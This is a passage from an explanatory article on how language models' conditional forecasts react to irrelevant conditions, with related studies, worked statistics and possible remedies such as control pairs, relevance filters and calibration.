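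CruxBench also doesn't have models estimate how much their own cruxes should change the forecast. A model that proposes a weak crux and expects it to matter little is not seeing a false link. Detecting a false link would require comparing the model's own branch gap for each crux with the market's reaction.

Dai and colleagues told three other models how Opus 4.6's cruxes had resolved, which improved those models' average Brier score on the target questions from 0.198 to 0.176. Real information can therefore help a forecast much more than the false link in the Eurovision example hurts it. The experiment did not include a control group that was told the outcome of an unrelated question, which would have measured false sensitivity on the same targets.

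### Cruxes chosen by people

In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of human cruxes, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used conditional forecasts instead of market prices. They turned their interviews about AI extinction risk into 75 questions, and eight highly skilled forecasters estimated how each answer would change their own forecast of extinction. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

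If a forecaster believed in a false link, it would raise a question's value in this calculation just as a real link would. The platform questions are a partial check, because a forecaster who reacted to everything would have rated them highly too. The best of them reached only 0.28% of the maximum possible value, compared with 6.34% for the best question from the interviews. But the platform questions were about AI too, so they were not control pairs.

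Even the direction of a real link can be hard to judge. The experts in the study thought extinction was more likely if AI systems first caused a serious incident, such as blocking many citizens from voting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such an incident might lower the risk by alarming governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question. Nobody can look up the correct answer to that dispute, but the correct answer for a control pair is known.

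### How models respond to relevant information

False gaps would matter less if models responded strongly and accurately to real evidence, because the real cruxes would then stand out. Studies of updating provide little evidence that models do this, though they used older or smaller models.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether patients had diabetes. The models first saw a random part of each patient's medical record, then the rest in the same conversation. For every model except GPT-4o, the probabilities predicted the diagnosis less well after the model had seen the full record. The task was diagnosis, not forecasting, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. The study shows that they handled relevant evidence badly, which is a different fault from reacting to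 irrelevant evidence.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found a more encouraging trend, with larger models following Bayes' rule more closely. They measured how a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's relative probabilities for Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the favourite author, and compared this change with the one the rule required, given the model's own probabilities for the sentence. All the models moved too little, and the ten in the main results moved only 30% to 48% as far as they should have, measured in log-odds. None had more than about 15 billion parameters or any training in following instructions.

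*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) is the study closest to forecasting. It paired 203 Metaculus questions with news that appeared while they were open, for a total of 1,613 pairs, and compared three small reasoning models and their base versions with the Metaculus community. The models usually changed their forecasts too little. But when the two larger reasoning models received all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item, they more often changed their forecasts in cases where the community's forecast had held steady.

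This is the closest these studies come to showing false sensitivity, but the evidence is weak. The news was mostly about the question, so the community's forecast may not have changed because the community had already taken the news into account. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, where the smallest possible change is about 10 points. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

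A model that moves too little on real evidence is a poor tool for finding cruxes, even if its false gaps are no larger. Suppose the model in the search example moves only 4 points, instead of 10, for the 20 real cruxes. The 10-point cut-off still lets in 73 false cruxes, but only about 3 real ones.

### What if the link is real?

In a large set of pairs, the reviewers have probably missed a few real links. The model was trained on far more text than any of them has read, so it might have found a connection between Eurovision and Brazilian interest rates. But an 11-point gap would need a remarkably strong common cause, and a missed link can't explain a gap on a lottery draw.

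Outcomes can test the claim for the whole set. When the condition resolves, the tester scores the model's forecast for the branch that happened, then scores the weighted average of its two branches, as if the model had ignored the condition. The branch forecasts will score better if the gaps reflect real knowledge, and the averages will score better if the gaps are false. With 11-point gaps like the one in the Eurovision example, the tester needs about 2,800 independent pairs for an 80% chance of telling real gaps from false ones. That is fewer than the 4,000 questions needed to compare two different models, because the two sets of forecasts here differ only in the gap.

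Asking the model to name the link is quicker but gives weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models predict the points on which their repeated forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions would disagree. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would. For example, when asked whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the model named the company's cash reserves, but the forecasts differed in the weight placed on a rival's recent bankruptcy. A model's account of what will drive its forecasts is therefore a poor guide to why they differ. The models may still have identified important factors, since a factor can matter even when every forecast agrees on it.

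### Does the fault matter for ordinary questions?

A model with large false gaps could still be an excellent forecaster on questions asked without a condition. Its record on resolved questions is direct evidence of that ability, and a failed control test is no reason to disregard that record.

It is unknown whether false sensitivity predicts accuracy, and the evidence from related faults is mixed. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Among the seven models Pal and colleagues tested, those that followed Bayes' rule more closely were also better at the diagnosis task, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But placing bets that matched a model's own probabilities was much less closely related to accuracy, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.64 depending on the type of bet and how Pal and colleagues measured the probabilities. With only seven models,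 even the 0.96 correlation could be different in another sample.

The fault could affect ordinary questions when an agent does research, because the agent reads a lot of irrelevant material and each piece could move its forecast slightly. Accuracy scores already include the resulting error, but they don't show how much of the total error it accounts for. Ordinary accuracy scores don't cover conditional forecasts, so users of those forecasts have much less evidence to weigh against a failed control test.

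### People make the same mistake

People also react to irrelevant information, as students did in experiments by Schwarz and colleagues. A false gap in a model's forecasts is a reason to prefer a human analyst only if the analyst's gaps are smaller. Nobody appears to have given people and models the same control pairs, so it is not yet known which would do better.

False gaps of the same size in human forecasts would still do less harm in a search for cruxes. People consider a handful of conditions, usually chosen for a reason, while a program can try 1,000. Averaging the forecasts of several people also cancels some of their errors. If eight forecasters have independent false gaps, each with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the standard deviation of their average is only 2.0 points. Averaging eight runs of one model reduces noise but leaves its false gaps at 5.6 points, because every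 run shares them. People's errors aren't fully independent either, since the wording of a question can mislead a whole group in the same direction, so the real advantage of a human panel would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

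## Can false sensitivity be reduced?

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy on pairs of unrelated forecasting questions, so the evidence for each remedy comes from other tasks. Any remedy needs testing on linked pairs too, because one that shrinks every gap equally leaves the model no better at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant conditions.

### Averaging more runs

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but does not remove the false link. If a model has a typical false gap of 5.6 points and σ is 5 points, its typical measured gap on control pairs is 9.0 points with one run per branch, 6.0 with ten and 5.6 with a hundred. Averaging ten runs is therefore worthwhile, but another ninety lower the measured gap by only 0.4 points.

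*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* gives an example of a systematic error that repeated runs would not remove. In one task, models read statements about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. Both groups behaved well at the same rate, but one had twice as many statements. An unbiased model should pick the less-described group about half the time, but GPT-5.2 picked it in 12% of 100 runs. More runs would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

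Averaging over different wordings or models could remove more of a false gap, because part of the gap may depend on the wording or the model. Any part common to all of them would remain.

### Asking first whether the condition matters

Before asking a model for a conditional forecast, a forecasting system can ask it whether the condition is relevant to the target question. If the answer is no, the software uses the unconditional forecast whether or not the condition is met. The software has to enforce this because Mondal and colleagues found models that correctly called two events independent but still gave probabilities that linked them.

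Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Risk Manager*, tested a similar filter on Kalshi's economics markets. They used a statistical test to pick the 100 pairs in which one market's past prices seemed most useful for predicting the other's. GPT-5-nano, told to be sceptical, then judged from the event descriptions whether a real mechanism connected each pair. The researchers traded on the 20 pairs with the best statistics and, separately, on the 20 that ranked highest after the model's judgement. Whenever the first market in a pair moved, they bought or sold the second and held the position for a week.

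Over 18 test periods, the filter reduced the average loss on a losing trade from $649 to $347 and raised the share of winning trades from 51.4% to 54.5%. In the periods after the model's training data ended, the average loss fell from $700 to $418, but the share of winning trades hardly changed (61.8% and 62.1%). The filter probably removed some fragile correlations, though trading results are indirect evidence of which links are real.

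The filter also let through at least one doubtful link. It moved a pair from 71st place to 5th on the grounds that a Japanese recession in 2026 would reduce American growth in the first quarter of 2025, even though that quarter would already be over. The trades on that pair made $700 anyway.

A model that invents a link when forecasting may invent it again when filtering. In the earlier example of a search for cruxes, 73 false cruxes and 10 real ones passed the 10-point cut-off. Suppose a filter keeps 70% of the real cruxes and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones. The list shrinks to about 15 false cruxes and 7 real ones, so about a third of it is real instead of 12%. If the filter instead accepts half of the false ones because it makes the same mistakes as the forecaster, only 16% of the list is real.

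The filter can also reject real but indirect links. In their prompt, Kim and colleagues asked for a causal mechanism and "not just correlation". A model that took this literally would reject the Mexican rate cut, which matters for Brazil mainly through a common cause. The filter should instead use the broader test suggested for screening pairs, whether the answer would change a well-informed person's forecast.

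### Reminding the model to be careful

The illusory-pattern study also tested reminders on three small open models. For the animals and a similar choice between two companies, the reminder was to compare only the proportion of positive statements. It included an explanation of the calculation and an example in which two groups of different sizes had equal proportions.

In a third task, the model read about suspicious coincidences, such as a burst of emails between a boss and a colleague the day before the boss refuses someone a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". The reminder in this task was to consider other explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty.

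| Model | Chose the less-described animals | Chose the less-described company | Rating of the coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama-8B-IT | 17%, then 25% with the reminder | 48%, then 50% | 5.94, then 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28%, then 50% | 37%, then 52% | 4.14, then 3.44 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 11%, then 24% | 66%, then 60% | 5.12, then 3.80 |

Eight of the nine results ended closer to neutral. But the reminder about the animals nearly revealed the answer, and two of the models still picked the less-described group no more than a quarter of the time. A forecasting prompt can't give that much help, because the person asking usually doesn't know whether the condition matters.

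The ninth result shows the opposite risk. DeepSeek's rating of the coincidences was already close to neutral, and the reminder pushed it well below. The researchers also wrote versions of these scenarios with direct evidence of a connection, but they report those results only without the reminder, so it is unclear whether the reminder makes models better at judging evidence or just less likely to see any connection. In a forecasting test, results on the linked pairs would show which.

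Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts helped somewhat. On the animal task, the models had picked the less-described group 31 percentage points less often than people did on average, and the extra sentence reduced this difference to 20 points.

The researchers also changed the models' internal activity directly, by taking the ten features that the reminder had changed most and pushing them in the same direction while the model wrote its answer. This raised Llama's choice of the less-described animals from 17% to 35%. Pushing ten randomly chosen features raised it to 29%, so much of the improvement may have little to do with those particular features. A push five times as strong made 37 of 100 answers unusable. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

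### Doing the Bayesian calculation outside the model

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them and looks for results that change a model's belief. It measures belief by asking the model many times whether a hypothesis is true. In a February 2026 update, they tested whether GPT-4o could combine an earlier belief with new evidence by itself.

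GPT-4o's initial belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After the researchers gave it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its belief fell to 0.51, about what would be expected with no prior belief. When they instead combined the earlier and later answers with an explicit Bayesian formula, the result was 0.74.

The formula preserved part of the prior, but it is crude. It counts the model's "true" and "false" answers from before and after the evidence and weights the before and after sets equally, so the result is close to the average of 0.96 and 0.51. If the 50 facts were equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left the belief at 0.96. The test also covered only one hypothesis.

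Equal weighting would average each branch of the Eurovision forecast with the unconditional 30%. The branches would move from 38% and 27% to 34% and 28.5%, halving the false gap to 5.5 points. It would also halve the gap for a Mexican rate cut, where the model may have been right. Agarwal and colleagues have since added a setting for the weight of new evidence, but someone still has to choose its value.

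In a stricter Bayesian method, the model estimates how likely a Nordic win is if Brazil cuts its rate, and how likely it is if Brazil doesn't. Software then multiplies the odds of a cut by the ratio of the two estimates. The model may be more likely to give equal estimates, as it should, when the question is put in this direction. But if it gives 34.5% and 24.2%, the calculation correctly applies a false link, and the probability of a cut given a Nordic win is still 38%, up from the unconditional 30%, as before.

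### Correcting the forecasts with control pairs

Epidemiologists use negative controls to correct results as well as to detect bias. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes the method with an example from Schuemie and colleagues, who compared the side effects of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin. Their negative control was ingrown nails, which neither drug causes.

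Researchers repeat the analysis with many such controls. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics and damage to the aorta, used 38 substances with no known causal link to the damage as controls, including vitamin C and a common hay fever drug. The researchers judged the estimate for the antibiotics against the spread of the 38 control estimates, which reflects both chance and bias, instead of against chance alone.

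Researchers can compare an observed gap with the gaps on control pairs. If the control gaps have a standard deviation of 6.0 points with ten runs per branch, about 7% of irrelevant conditions would produce a gap of at least 11 points, compared with about one in a million from noise alone.

The tester can also shrink the gap itself. Suppose each measured gap is the sum of a real part, which the evidence justifies, and a false part. Let τ² be the variance of the real parts among the conditions of interest, and ν² the variance of the gaps on control pairs. If both parts average zero and are unrelated to each other, multiplying every gap by *w* gives an average squared error of:

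(1 − *w*)²τ² + *w*²ν²

The first term is the real movement that the correction removes, and the second is the false movement that it leaves in. The total is smallest when:

*w* = τ² / (τ² + ν²)

If ν is 0.056 and an analyst has chosen promising conditions whose real gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, *w* is 0.76, and an 11-point gap shrinks to 8.4 points. With the same ν, if a program tries conditions of which only 2% matter, each justifying a gap of 0.10 up or down, τ² is 0.02 × 0.10² = 0.0002. Then *w* is only 0.06, and the 11-point gap shrinks to 0.7 points.

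Multiplying every gap by the same number doesn't change their order, so it can't help a program choose which cruxes to keep. It also shrinks the gaps for the few real cruxes by the same proportion as the rest. A better calculation for the program's pool estimates the chance that each gap comes from a real crux. If the false gaps follow a normal distribution, that chance is about 55% for a gap of 20 points, and the best estimate of the justified gap is 5.5 points, compared with 1.2 points under the single multiplier.

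The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **False gaps are the same size on real conditions as on control pairs.** This is the weakest assumption, for the reasons that make it hard to generalise from a failed test. The control pairs should at least resemble the real conditions in subject and wording.
- **False gaps average zero.** If the model tends to raise its forecasts whenever something happens, the tester should subtract that average first.
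- **The model responds fully to real evidence.** If it already moves too little, shrinking its gaps makes the error worse. Epidemiologists add positive controls when they calibrate confidence intervals, and linked pairs could serve the same purpose here.
- **The tester knows τ².** Subtracting ν² from the variance of all the gaps in the pool gives an estimate. In the program's pool, though, the gaps would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, compared with 5.6 on control pairs. Even 1,000 conditions would not reliably reveal such a small difference.

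The value of ν also applies only to one model, prompt and number of runs. If the measured gaps still contain noise, ν² must include it.

### Revising related forecasts together

FutureSearch's world modelling method groups related questions into themes and revises forecasts that don't fit a single view of each theme. Its paper *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but together they imply that if Russia did invade another European country, it would almost certainly invade Austria. The method would raise the first forecast a little and lower the second a lot.

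The company tested the method with nine agents on its own benchmark, BTF-3. It reports that the Brier score improved for all nine, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and that four of the gains were statistically significant. Among the forecasts that changed, the average gain was 0.0048. The agents that needed the most revision tended to gain the most. These are all the company's own figures. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page isn't an independent check, because the scores it lists come from FutureSearch.

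A review of this kind could in principle catch the Eurovision link, which consistency checks miss. A reviewing model that saw 38% and 27% together might flag the difference, since a song contest shouldn't affect a central bank. But FutureSearch reports no results for conditional forecasts, so the gains on BTF-3 don't show that a review catches such links.

Grouping could also spread a false link. Suppose the reviewing model puts ten questions that mention central banks into one theme, including the ones about Brazil's interest rate and Sweden's banknotes, and predicts that central banks will be unusually active in 2027. It might then raise all ten forecasts. A false link between two questions would spread to all 45 pairs, and the forecasts would look more consistent.

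FutureSearch argues that forecasts are unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because each one would have to be defensible by itself while all of them erred in a coordinated direction. But a mistaken shared view could produce that coordination. A tester could check for this by changing one forecast by 20 points before the review and seeing whether any unrelated forecasts move.

The method can also interfere with a control test. By default, the product compares each new forecast with the customer's earlier ones and with forecasts that other customers have published. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* advises customers to switch this comparison off when they repeat a question or compare two versions of it, because earlier answers pull later ones towards them. If it stayed on, the answer in one Eurovision branch could shift the other closer and hide the gap between them. Repeated runs would also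 agree more than independent ones, so the noise floor would look too low.

### Training on control pairs

A developer could train a model to give the same forecast in both branches of a control pair, but the model might learn to ignore every condition, including relevant ones. No published study appears to have tried this training.

Suppose training penalises the squared distance between the model's gap and the correct one. The model starts with false gaps of 5.6 points on all pairs, which gives an average penalty of 0.0031. If 2% of the training pairs are linked, with correct gaps of 10 points, a model that never updates has an average penalty of only 0.0002. Training would therefore push the model towards never updating, which would make it useless. Linked pairs would have to make up about a third of the set before a model that never updates scored worse than the original.

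A model could also learn to recognise the test. If every training pair that mentions a song contest is a control pair, the model can learn to ignore song contests without learning anything about relevance. It would do well on new Eurovision pairs but might still react to the Swedish banknote.

The developer can make this shortcut fail by using the same conditions in related and unrelated pairs. A Nordic win at Eurovision is irrelevant to Brazilian interest rates, but it is strong evidence that a Nordic country will host the contest in 2028, because the winner usually hosts the next one. Likewise, a Mexican rate cut is evidence about what Brazil's central bank will do, but not about who will win Eurovision. The model then can't find the right answer from the condition alone and has to consider both questions.

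The developer should also hold out some control pairs and linked pairs whose subjects and wordings do not appear in training. Large gaps on the held-out control pairs would suggest that the model had learned to recognise the training examples. If the gaps shrank on both the held-out control pairs and the held-out linked pairs, the model would have learned to ignore conditions in general.
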